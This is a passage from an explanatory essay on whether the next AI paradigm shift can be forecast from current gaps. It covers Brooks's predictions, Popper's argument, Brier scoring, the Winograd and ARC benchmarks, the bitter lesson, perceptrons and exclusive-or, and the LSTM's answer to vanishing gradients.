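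Even on the favourable reading, the date is only modest evidence of skill. Brooks's review of 2022 says that neural networks had been AI's next big thing three times, and it names seven other ideas that had a shot at the title. Ten in the 62 years from 1956 to 2018 is about one every six years. If such things arrived at random at that rate, the chance that the first one after his forecast would fall in the five years from 2023 to 2027 is

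e^(−5/6) − e^(−10/6) ≈ 0.43 − 0.19 ≈ 0.25

The rate is rough, since Brooks did not mean his list to be complete, but at one every four years the chance would still be about 20%. He was right once, against odds of three or four to one. His claim that the papers already existed was also correct, but it did little to identify the method. He believed that the winner was among hundreds or thousands of projects, and a random pick from a thousand has a 0.1% chance of being right.

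Brooks based his successful forecast on a pattern in the field rather than on gaps: there is always a next big thing, and it comes from work already under way. He did worse when he reasoned from what current systems lacked. Neuro-symbolic AI was his best guess for less than a year, and in 2022 he had considered transformers specifically and judged them to be more of the same. These guesses were few and hedged, so they are only weak evidence against reasoning from gaps.

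Another of Brooks's 2018 predictions did name a gap. He predicted a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into recognizable, repeated patterns, with a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and products in 2025. Language models fixed the repeated patterns but not the long-term context. In 2026 Brooks judged that he had been too optimistic. He thought the agent might even have arrived if language models had not come along, and that a version built on them would need some form of memory for past events and probably continuous updating of the model. The next big thing had arrived in the period he predicted, but it did not close this gap, which he had expected to close at about the same time.

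### Popper's argument against predicting knowledge

Perhaps Brooks couldn't have named the method in 2018 however hard he tried. The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason for thinking so in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking theories, Marxism among them, whose supporters claim to have found laws of historical development. The core of his argument has two premises and a conclusion:

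1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history by such methods.

Few people would dispute that knowledge influences history, and a new AI paradigm plainly depends on new knowledge. Popper's second premise, that we cannot scientifically predict the future growth of our knowledge, is the controversial one. He argued that no scientist or calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results, because it would have to produce them in order to predict them, and by then it would be too late for a prediction. He thought the same held for a whole society of scientists.

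In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The man describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it later.

The argument needs three premises to apply to AI: the next paradigm rests on an idea that nobody has yet, predicting an idea requires being able to state it, and anyone who can state an idea already has it. If all three are true, nobody can predict the next paradigm.

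This argument is strong when applied to the exact method, because anyone who can specify the method already has the idea. Its weak point is the assumption that nobody has the idea yet. The transformer had already been published when Brooks made his forecast, and if years usually pass between a paper and its adoption, the next method may already be published too. A defender of Popper could answer that nobody yet knows that this method, rather than one of its thousand rivals, will work at large scale, but a forecaster doesn't need to know this. She can give a published method a 10% chance of winning, and if about one in ten of the methods she gives that chance do win, she has predicted something.

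The argument is much weaker for gaps and families, because people can describe what a discovery will do without being able to state the discovery itself. In 1940 a doctor could have predicted a polio vaccine. The gap was obvious, and vaccines were a promising family because they had worked against smallpox, rabies and yellow fever. The doctor couldn't have described how Jonas Salk's team would make the vaccine in the 1950s, by growing the virus in monkey kidney cells and killing it with formaldehyde, but the prediction didn't depend on those details.

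Such forecasts are possible but not necessarily reliable. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The gap was as clear as it had been with polio, and the expected family of solution was the same, yet more than forty years later no HIV vaccine is in general use. Ideas that nobody has had yet also limit what anyone can predict about gaps. Which gap closes first depends partly on which idea people have first, and a family that nobody has conceived is hard to name in advance, as the wheel was in the Stone Age and argon was for Mendeleev.

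Popper did not think he had refuted every kind of social prediction. He accepted, for example, that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. So Google DeepMind's claim that predicting paradigm shifts is "near impossible" is much easier to defend when applied to predicting the exact method of a shift than to predicting which gap the shift will close.

### Scoring a forecast of the gap

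Forecasts of gaps and families are best given as probabilities, and a common way to score these is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The forecaster lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability p. Afterwards, the outcome that happened counts as 1 and all the others as 0. Her score is the sum of the squared differences:

B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where oᵢ is the 1 or 0 for outcome i. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 2.

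Suppose people agree on five candidate gaps and the next shift will close exactly one of them. A forecaster with no opinion gives each gap a 20% chance. Whichever one closes, her score is 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80. A bolder forecaster puts 50% on continual learning and 12.5% on each of the others. If the shift closes the continual learning gap, the score is 0.5² + 4 × 0.125² ≈ 0.31. If it closes another, the score is 0.5² + 0.875² + 3 × 0.125² ≈ 1.06.

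| Forecast | Score if the favourite closes | Score if another gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on each gap | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% on a favourite, 12.5% on each other | 0.31 | 1.06 |
| 100% on a favourite | 0 | 2 |

The bold forecaster gains 0.49 by being right and loses 0.26 by being wrong, so on average she beats the forecaster with no opinion if her favourites come true more than 35% of the time. If she gave her favourites a 50% chance and they came true only 30% of the time, she would do worse than the forecaster with no opinion, despite knowing more. She would do better to say 30%, because the Brier score gives the best average result to people who report the probabilities they believe.

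The next shift may also close a gap that isn't on the list. If so, the even forecast scores 1.20 and the bold one 1.31, since both gave no probability to that outcome. A more careful forecaster might put 25% on "something else" and 15% on each of the five listed gaps. She would score 0.68 if an unlisted gap closed, more than 0.5 better than the even forecast, and 0.88 if a listed one closed, 0.08 worse. Lists of missing pieces rarely include a probability for "something else".

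Everyone also has to agree beforehand on what will count as a correct prediction. In January 2023, Brooks remarked that one might classify ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2 as neuro-symbolic, because both contain a lot of machinery besides a trained network. Someone who had bet on neuro-symbolic AI a year earlier could cite that classification and claim to have won, while a critic could still say the bet had failed. The counts of graduate applications that Brooks suggested would have been a better test if anyone had agreed to collect them.

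The biggest obstacle is that there are so few cases. Under the working definition, leading language models have gone through one paradigm shift since 2017. Someone guessing blindly among five gaps would get one shift right 20% of the time, and at least three out of five right about 6% of the time, but at the recent pace five shifts would take decades. One correct call is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's method works, and any assessment of the method has to rely more on the reasons behind the call.

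### The argument from missing pieces in four premises

People who infer the next paradigm from today's gaps seldom spell out their reasoning. To get from "models lack X" to "the next paradigm will be method M", they need four premises:

1. The gap is real: present systems lack X, and the goal requires it.
2. More of the same will not close the gap.
3. The gap shows which method will close it.
4. The next paradigm shift will be the one that closes this gap.

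Each of them can fail even if the ones before it hold. The gap in long-term memory, for example, would not be real for a job in which saved notes work just as well. If it is real, cheaper and longer prompts might still close it. If they don't, a researcher has to choose among remedies, such as a separate module of changing weights, frequent retraining of the whole network, or something nobody has tried. Even if she chooses the right one, companies may first replace the transformer's attention to cut costs, which would leave memory for a later shift.

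Suppose that she finds the argument fairly convincing at every step. She is 90% sure that the gap is real. If it is, she gives even odds that more of the same will fail to close it. If it does fail, she thinks there is a 40% chance that she has inferred the right method from the gap, and if she has, even odds that this will be the next shift. These numbers are only illustrative. The probability that all four premises hold is

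0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.09

Her confidence falls from 90% to 45%, then to 18% and then to 9%, although she thought no premise was very unlikely. If the four premises were equally probable, each would need to be at least 84% likely for the argument to be more likely right than wrong.

She can be more confident if she forecasts only the gap, because that forecast doesn't need the premise about the method. If the probability that this gap is next in line stays at 50%, the forecast has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 23%. That is more than twice the earlier figure, but hardly better than the 20% that a person with no opinion would give each of five gaps.

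Brooks made a cautious forecast of this kind in his 2026 scorecard. He pointed out that training a leading language model costs billions of dollars and that the weights take up more than a terabyte of memory, too much for a phone or a cheap robot. The cost gives researchers a strong financial reason to replace central parts of the present approach: the artificial neuron of 1960, the way engineers arrange neurons into networks, and the way the networks learn. Brooks accepted that the gap was real and pressing, but he did not claim that it pointed to a method. He named no replacement and predicted that by 2036 there would be several candidates and no clear winner.

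Multiplying probabilities in this way can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this case to warn of a "multiple-stage fallacy". People forget that a candidate who has passed the first few stages is probably stronger than they had thought, so the odds at later stages should go up. The same could be true here. If the gap is real and years of scaling have failed to close it, many more researchers will be working on it, which should raise the odds both that someone finds a remedy and that it comes next.

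A conclusion can also be true when the argument for it fails. Method M might become the next paradigm because it saves money, or because it closes a gap that nobody had listed. If the chance of this is 5% when at least one of the four premises is false, the total probability is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.05, or about 14%. Most of the forecaster's confidence in M would then come from the argument from missing pieces, but she should still expect that M won't become the next paradigm.

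## Whether closing a gap takes a new method

The second premise of the argument from missing pieces is that more of the same will not close the gap. Researchers once had good reasons to believe this about common sense, learning from a few examples and solving unfamiliar puzzles. AI systems now do well on the best-known tests of all three. Whether more of the same got them there depends on which year's methods are the baseline and how much a method can change before it counts as new.

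### Common sense

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. He thought that programs failed outside narrow subjects because they lacked knowledge that every child has, and that a program could not learn much by reading until it already had a lot of knowledge. His staff typed facts and rules into the system in a formal language based on logic, and an inference program combined them to answer questions. A rule might state that an object too big for one container is also too big for a smaller one. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by itself. When he died in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of facts and rules and had some commercial uses, but it had not reached that point.

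In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test for this kind of knowledge, the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers its history. The challenge's most famous item asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large". If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The tester picks one of the two versions at random, so a trick that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, works only half the time.

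Levesque also tried to exclude sentences that could be resolved by either of two shortcuts. He ruled out one in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant (or, in another version, carcinogenic), since pills can't be pregnant. He also ruled out one in which a racecar passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. The remaining sentences seemed to require knowing how things like packing work.

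The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. The best of six systems scored 58% on related pronoun problems, taken mostly from books. Most of the other systems relied on hand-coded knowledge that covered only what the published examples needed, so they did no better than chance on new problems. On the standard set of 273 sentences, pretrained transformers fine-tuned on similar problems reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people.

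In 2011 it was correct to say that the methods of the day would not pass this test. The systems that passed it used the transformer and large-scale pretraining, neither of which was in use in 2011. By 2018 the same claim was wrong, even though systems built on BERT, an early pretrained transformer from Google, did no better on one version of the test than a program that always gave the most common answer. A model of the same kind had scored 89% on that version by June 2019, though the earlier results would naturally have suggested that pretraining could not supply common sense.

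Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped build the test, deny that passing it closed the gap. They now think they were wrong to assume that a machine would need common sense to work out the pronouns just because people seem to use it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Other researchers later found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repair, which is solvable this way because people write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees.

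But those 37 sentences account for little of the final score. A system that got all of them right and guessed the other 236 would average about 57%. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, got 88 to 90% without fine-tuning for the task, although some of the sentences had appeared in its training data. It scored 77.7% on WinoGrande, a larger set whose makers had filtered out many shortcuts, compared with 94% for people. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande.

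Kocijan and colleagues doubted that any collection of small, similar questions could test common sense. They suggested having systems give free-form answers to questions about long documents, or carry out new tasks from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely. The models still make odd mistakes, so whether the gap has closed is debatable, but it has narrowed on far more than pronoun questions, and hand-written rules contributed little to that progress.

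### Learning from a few examples

In the 2010s a neural network usually needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task, whereas a person might need one. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people and programs one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character among twenty. People had an error rate of 4.5%, a standard deep network 13.5%, and the researchers' program 3.3%. Their program treated each character as a short procedure for drawing strokes and searched for the procedure most likely to have produced the image. Learning by finding a small program that explains the examples is called program induction.

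Other researchers tried meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. One popular algorithm searched for starting weights that would let a network learn a new task in a few training steps. Both groups assumed that ordinary training on more data would not produce a network that learns quickly.

OpenAI's engineers tried a simpler method, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). They trained GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, to predict text. It had ten times as many weights as any earlier model that used all its weights for every token. To teach it a task, they put examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and did not change its weights.

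| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Winograd schemas | 88.3% | 89.7% | 88.6% |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The first row is the best evidence of learning from examples. The model had to recover "succession", for instance, from a string with punctuation marks and spaces between the letters. Few people write like that, so the model had probably not been trained on the task. Its score rose eightfold when it was given examples. Examples made almost no difference on Winograd schemas, which suggests that the model already had the ability they require.

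GPT-3 only partly closed the gap. With 32 examples per task, it averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. A version of BERT fine-tuned on 125,000 examples scored 69.0, but the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

Researchers who had said that meta-learning was necessary could claim to be partly right, since Brown and colleagues use that word for what GPT-3 does. Ordinary text contains many small repeated tasks, such as lists of names with dates, and a model that learns to continue them also learns to pick up a pattern quickly. On this account, meta-learning was needed but did not require a special algorithm. Brown and colleagues say they could not tell how often the model learned a task from scratch and how often it recognized one from its training. GPT-3 also needed fewer examples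 for each new task only after training on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, said that scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits and that a different approach would have to supplement it. It suggested learning goals from people, reinforcement learning and training on images, all of which are now common in leading systems. So the paper that reported scaling's most famous success also accepted that closing other gaps would take new methods, and later developments have mostly supported that view. As the paper expected, these methods were added to pretraining and did not replace it.

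### Abstract puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI research had confused skill with intelligence. Developers can make a system skilled at a game by giving it unlimited practice. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. To measure it, he published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1).

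Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. Chollet made all 1,000 puzzles by hand, gave each its own rule and kept 200 private, so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for them. The puzzles assume only ideas that young children have, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

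Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach ARC. He proposed program synthesis instead. A developer would write a small programming language for operations on grids, and the solver would generate programs in that language. It would keep the programs that reproduced all the example pairs, rank them by simplicity or probability, and run the best three on the new grid. Chollet called his claims about the implications of such a solver "highly speculative" and warned that ARC might contain shortcuts he had not foreseen.

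For five years the results supported him. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the leading method on the first puzzles was a brute-force search through operations such as flips and rotations. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored 5%. Contestants then improved on brute force with test-time training, in which a small pretrained model is trained further on the examples in each puzzle, and on altered copies of them, before it answers. This raised scores from roughly 20–30% to over 40%.

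In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Two people who had tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Chollet announced the result himself and called it a genuine breakthrough.

His organization, now called the ARC Prize Foundation, has since made two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the grids but has more complex rules. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games without instructions, in which a system has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how efficiently a system acts, so a system can make some progress and still score very low.

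| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3, with the most computation | 87.5% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the yearly contest | 24% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
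| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The last two rows come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) and describe the same model on the same day, run with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model, carries out the model's moves and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so the foundation uses its score, 62.7%, for comparisons. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing a long record of play, which raised the score by 37 points.

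Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) verified in *ARC Prize 2025* that a harness from the company Poetiq had already raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% by making the model check and revise its answers. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. In both cases engineers closed much of a measured gap without changing the model's weights.

### Did scale or a new method solve the puzzles?

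Chollet and colleagues credit a change of method. They say the common element in recent progress is the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly attempts one puzzle, gets feedback and improves its attempt. It can do this by revising a program, a chain of reasoning in words or the network's own weights. They consider the invention and scaling of long written reasoning comparable in importance to that of the transformer. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) likewise describes a move from fixed solvers to ones that learn or search during each puzzle.

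The evidence for this reading is strong. Models got much larger between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose by only five points. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was its largest model up to then but had no training in long reasoning, and it scored about 10%. Some tiny networks did better. One with 7 million weights, which revises its answer up to sixteen times, reached 45%. Another, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights, about a twenty-millionth as many as DeepSeek's larger model. It solved 20% of the puzzles without pretraining, learning each one in about 20 minutes on a single graphics card.

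A defender of scaling can answer that o3 was still a deep network that OpenAI had trained by making small changes to its weights, an approach Chollet had said would not work. Its score also rose by 12 points when it used more computation. Since then, scores on each new ARC test have started at a few percent or less and risen with later models, and no company has announced that it replaced a central part of the recipe.

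Chollet seems right about the recipe of 2020. Making GPT-3 bigger would not have reached 87% on ARC at any price a company would pay. But OpenAI got there by adding a stage of training and a great deal of computation at inference, which is not a paradigm shift under the working definition. In 2019, the correct forecast from ARC would have been a new way of using deep networks, not the end of deep learning.

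*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the foundation's report on that year's contest, predicted that test-time training would be the main way for language models to improve on tasks outside their pretraining. If leading companies had adopted it, their models' weights would now change during use, abandoning a central part of the recipe. Instead, they got most of the benefit by having models reason in words, with the weights frozen.

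It is also uncertain how much of the gap closed. Chollet and colleagues think that reasoning models still depend on having seen similar material. They noticed that Gemini 3's written reasoning used ARC's usual colours for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt had not mentioned colours or ARC. The drop to 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 supports their view, because a system that could adapt to anything new should not have fallen so far when the format changed. The recovery within six months is evidence against it, unless the later models had practised on similar games.

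### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a general reason to doubt claims that a gap needs a special remedy. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use growing computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion mainly through massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off and a method based on search or learning overtakes it.

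The reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a hand-built system makes errors on 20% of cases and gains nothing from a faster computer, while a general method starts at 40% and loses a tenth of its errors each time its computation doubles. The general method catches up when

0.40 × 0.9ⁿ = 0.20

which takes n ≈ 6.6 doublings. At one doubling every two years, the pace that OpenAI estimated for landmark AI results before 2012, that is 13 years, long enough for the hand-built system to look like the right answer. At the later pace of one every 3.4 months, it is less than two years.

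Cyc and Lake's stroke-drawing program both fit Sutton's lesson very well. But the lesson favors general methods over built-in knowledge, and gives no reason to think that the present general method is the last one. The transformer was a new method, and it replaced its predecessors partly because it used computation better. Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that scale, and long reasoning resembles search, so the ARC results are consistent with his lesson however one interprets them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton criticized language models, arguing that they can't learn from their own experience. The importance of that gap is still disputed.

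Even if scaling has closed many gaps, it may not close the next one. Tsvi makes this point in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between two researchers who use only their first names. He says that people who expect AGI soon see AI performing many new tasks and infer that it will soon succeed at truly novel ones, and he asks what justifies that inference. He thinks a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very long search, and that people have few of them.

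His opponent, Abram, points out that the companies have changed their training methods before. A model that only imitates human text can do little better than the people who wrote it. Training on human preferences raises this limit, because people can recognize a better answer than they could write. Training on problems that software can check raises it further, because nobody has to judge the answer. Abram expects more such changes. When another participant compared the search for missing abilities to a game of whack-a-mole, Abram replied that researchers who miss can try again as often as they like.

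This is a good argument that progress will continue but a poor one against the second premise. If models passed each ceiling only after companies changed how they trained them, then continuing with the existing methods was not enough. Abram and Tsvi actually disagree about how large the remaining changes will be and how slowly they will come.

The three gaps in this section are also a biased sample, since they are famous partly because AI systems closed them. Few people would illustrate what scaling can do with a gap that stayed open, such as long-term memory storage, where Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4.

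If scores on a task stay flat as models grow, a forecaster can't safely infer that scaling will fail to close the gap. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, and still smaller versions also did badly. The full model, 13 times larger, got 80% right. On ARC-AGI-1, scores for models without long reasoning also stayed low for years, but a new kind of training produced the jump. Before the jumps, the two curves would have looked much alike.

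### How experts divide

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed researchers for its report *Future of AI Research* (March 2025). Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents therefore agreed with the second premise when it is applied to all the remaining gaps together.

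It is less clear what they were rejecting. A respondent who took "current approaches" to mean larger pretrained models could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI from transformers with more reinforcement learning, better harnesses and saved notes. Another could give the same answer because they expected deep learning to fail. Wording matters a great deal in such surveys. In a 2023 survey of researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The AAAI's respondents also answered before most of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 and all of the progress on ARC-AGI-3.

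*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, calls the sufficiency of scaling "arguably the central disagreement" in AGI forecasting. Language models drafted most of the text, and people directed, checked and revised it, so the review is more useful as a summary of positions than as independent evidence for any of them.

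The review separates the question of whether performance will keep improving as computation grows from the question of whether that improvement leads to general intelligence. People often confuse the two, but a person can say yes to the first and no to the second. For example, they might expect next-word prediction to get steadily better without ever producing a system that learns on the job. Some people see no reason in principle for the trend to stop, and think that models with tools and long reasoning are already learning something general. Others expect limits. Some of them think that better architectures or training will be enough, while others think that language models lack essentials such as an understanding of cause and effect.

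Believers in scaling and sceptics are closer than they seem. According to Sarma and colleagues, even the strongest believers expect incremental improvements to algorithms along the way, and many sceptics expect the path to AGI to run through deep learning. A believer and a sceptic might therefore be predicting the same system, deep learning with a few good ideas added. Some sceptics go much further and hold that current models also cannot invent the methods that would replace them, so people will have to.

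Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, especially from whether those models do better on tasks unlike anything in their training. That evidence would be less conclusive if a company also changed its training methods, because it would be hard to tell which change caused the improvement. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than models from six months earlier, but OpenAI credits work on several stages of its training. Testing the effect of scale alone would require training a much larger model with last year's method, and a company that has a better method has little reason to pay for that.

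## Whether a gap shows which method will close it

Researchers can know that a gap is real, and that scaling won't close it, without knowing what to build instead. The third premise of the argument from missing pieces is that the gap shows them what to build. How much it shows depends on how specific the diagnosis is. If someone has proved that a certain kind of network can't do a task, a remedy has to break at least one of the proof's assumptions. But almost any method could count as a remedy if critics say only that models lack judgement.

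### Exclusive-or and backpropagation

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. A single-layer perceptron can compute exclusive-or only if it meets all four conditions in the third column.

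| Inputs x₁, x₂ | Exclusive-or | Condition for one layer | Two layers: h₁ | Two layers: h₂ | Two layers: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights meet all four conditions, so no amount of training will find them.

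A second layer solves the problem. Let the hidden unit h₁ be 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, let h₂ be 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and let the output be 1 if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5. Then h₁ is 1 when at least one input is 1, and h₂ is 1 only when both are, so h₁ − h₂ is 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, proved limits of this kind for harder tasks. They studied machines that weigh evidence from many detectors, each of which responds to part of an image. Training changes the weights but not the detectors. They showed that if every detector covers only a small region, no choice of weights lets the machine tell whether a figure is in one piece. Their proof starts with a long figure in two pieces. A change at the left end joins the pieces, and so does a change at the right end, but making both changes separates them again. Suppose the original figure has a score of s, and the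 two changes add a and b. No detector covers both ends, so making both changes adds a + b. If the machine accepts a figure as being in one piece when its score exceeds a threshold θ, then classifying the first three figures correctly requires s ≤ θ, s + a > θ and s + b > θ. It follows that s + a + b > θ, so the machine wrongly accepts the last figure. This is exclusive-or again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

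The proof left several remedies open. Minsky and Papert stressed that learning at a useful speed "presupposes some significant prior structure", which suggests designing the detectors for the task instead of choosing them at random. They also noted that a well-planned sequential program can avoid much computation by using what it has already found to decide what to compute next. A third remedy was to add layers. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, they saw no reason to expect the single-layer machine's virtues to carry over to a many-layered version, but called it an important research problem to confirm or reject their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem, a proof that training would find good weights.

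O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That seems harsh on two people who labelled their judgement intuitive and asked others to test it. Many of their readers were less careful. According to Lehigh University's library exhibit *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, their criticism made neural networks unpopular as a field for a time.

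Anyone could set the weights for exclusive-or by hand, but on real tasks a network has to find its own hidden units. Small adjustments can't do this with hard thresholds. If a unit's sum is 0.3 and its threshold is 0.5, a slight change to a weight leaves the output at 0, so the error doesn't change and gives no hint of which way to go. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how well networks could learn with a smooth curve σ in place of the threshold. For a hidden unit with input x, weight w and weighted sum z, which affects the output y through a weight v, the effect of w on the error is

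∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · v · σ′(z) · x

The formula starts with the error at the output and works back through each connection, hence the name backpropagation. In one demonstration, a network with two hidden units learned to tell whether a row of six 0s and 1s was symmetrical, which no single layer can do. It needed 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. Backpropagation had no theorem of the kind Minsky and Papert had imagined. It can settle on poor weights, but in practice it usually finds good ones.

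Here the diagnosis was a good guide to a family of methods. The proof covered machines that learn only one layer of weights, and the eventual remedy was to learn more than one. But the proof didn't show how to train several layers, and for most of the years between the proof and the remedy, AI researchers preferred hand-written symbols and rules. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963 and its reinvention to 1976. If she is right, a version of the remedy existed six years before *Perceptrons* came out.

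### Vanishing gradients and the LSTM

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Suppose the first word of a text determines the right answer after the hundredth. To learn this, backpropagation has to work out how the final error would change if the state after the first word had been slightly different. The result is a product with one factor for every step in between. If the state is a single number and each factor is 0.9, a hundred steps give

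0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

Over ten steps the product is 0.35, about 13,000 times as large. The network therefore adjusts to recent words but barely to distant ones. Factors slightly above 1 cause the opposite problem, since 1.1¹⁰⁰ is nearly 14,000, which makes the updates far too large.

Sepp Hochreiter, then a student at the Technical University of Munich, diagnosed this problem in his 1991 thesis. In 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy, the long short-term memory network or LSTM. Its central part is a memory cell c, which changes by addition:

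cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

Here gₜ is new content and iₜ is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the new content enters. The old value carries over with a factor of exactly 1, so its contribution doesn't shrink, even after a hundred steps. Another gate controls how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives. The LSTM learned artificial tasks that depended on a clue from more than 1,000 steps earlier. A later version multiplies cₜ₋₁ by a third gate, which lets the network clear the cell. If that gate stays at 0.999, about 90% of the signal remains after a hundred steps.

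This gap is the closest in this section to the blanks in Mendeleev's periodic table, because the diagnosis includes a number that the remedy has to reach. A researcher who understood the product could see that its factors had to stay near 1, and the memory cell implements that requirement almost directly.

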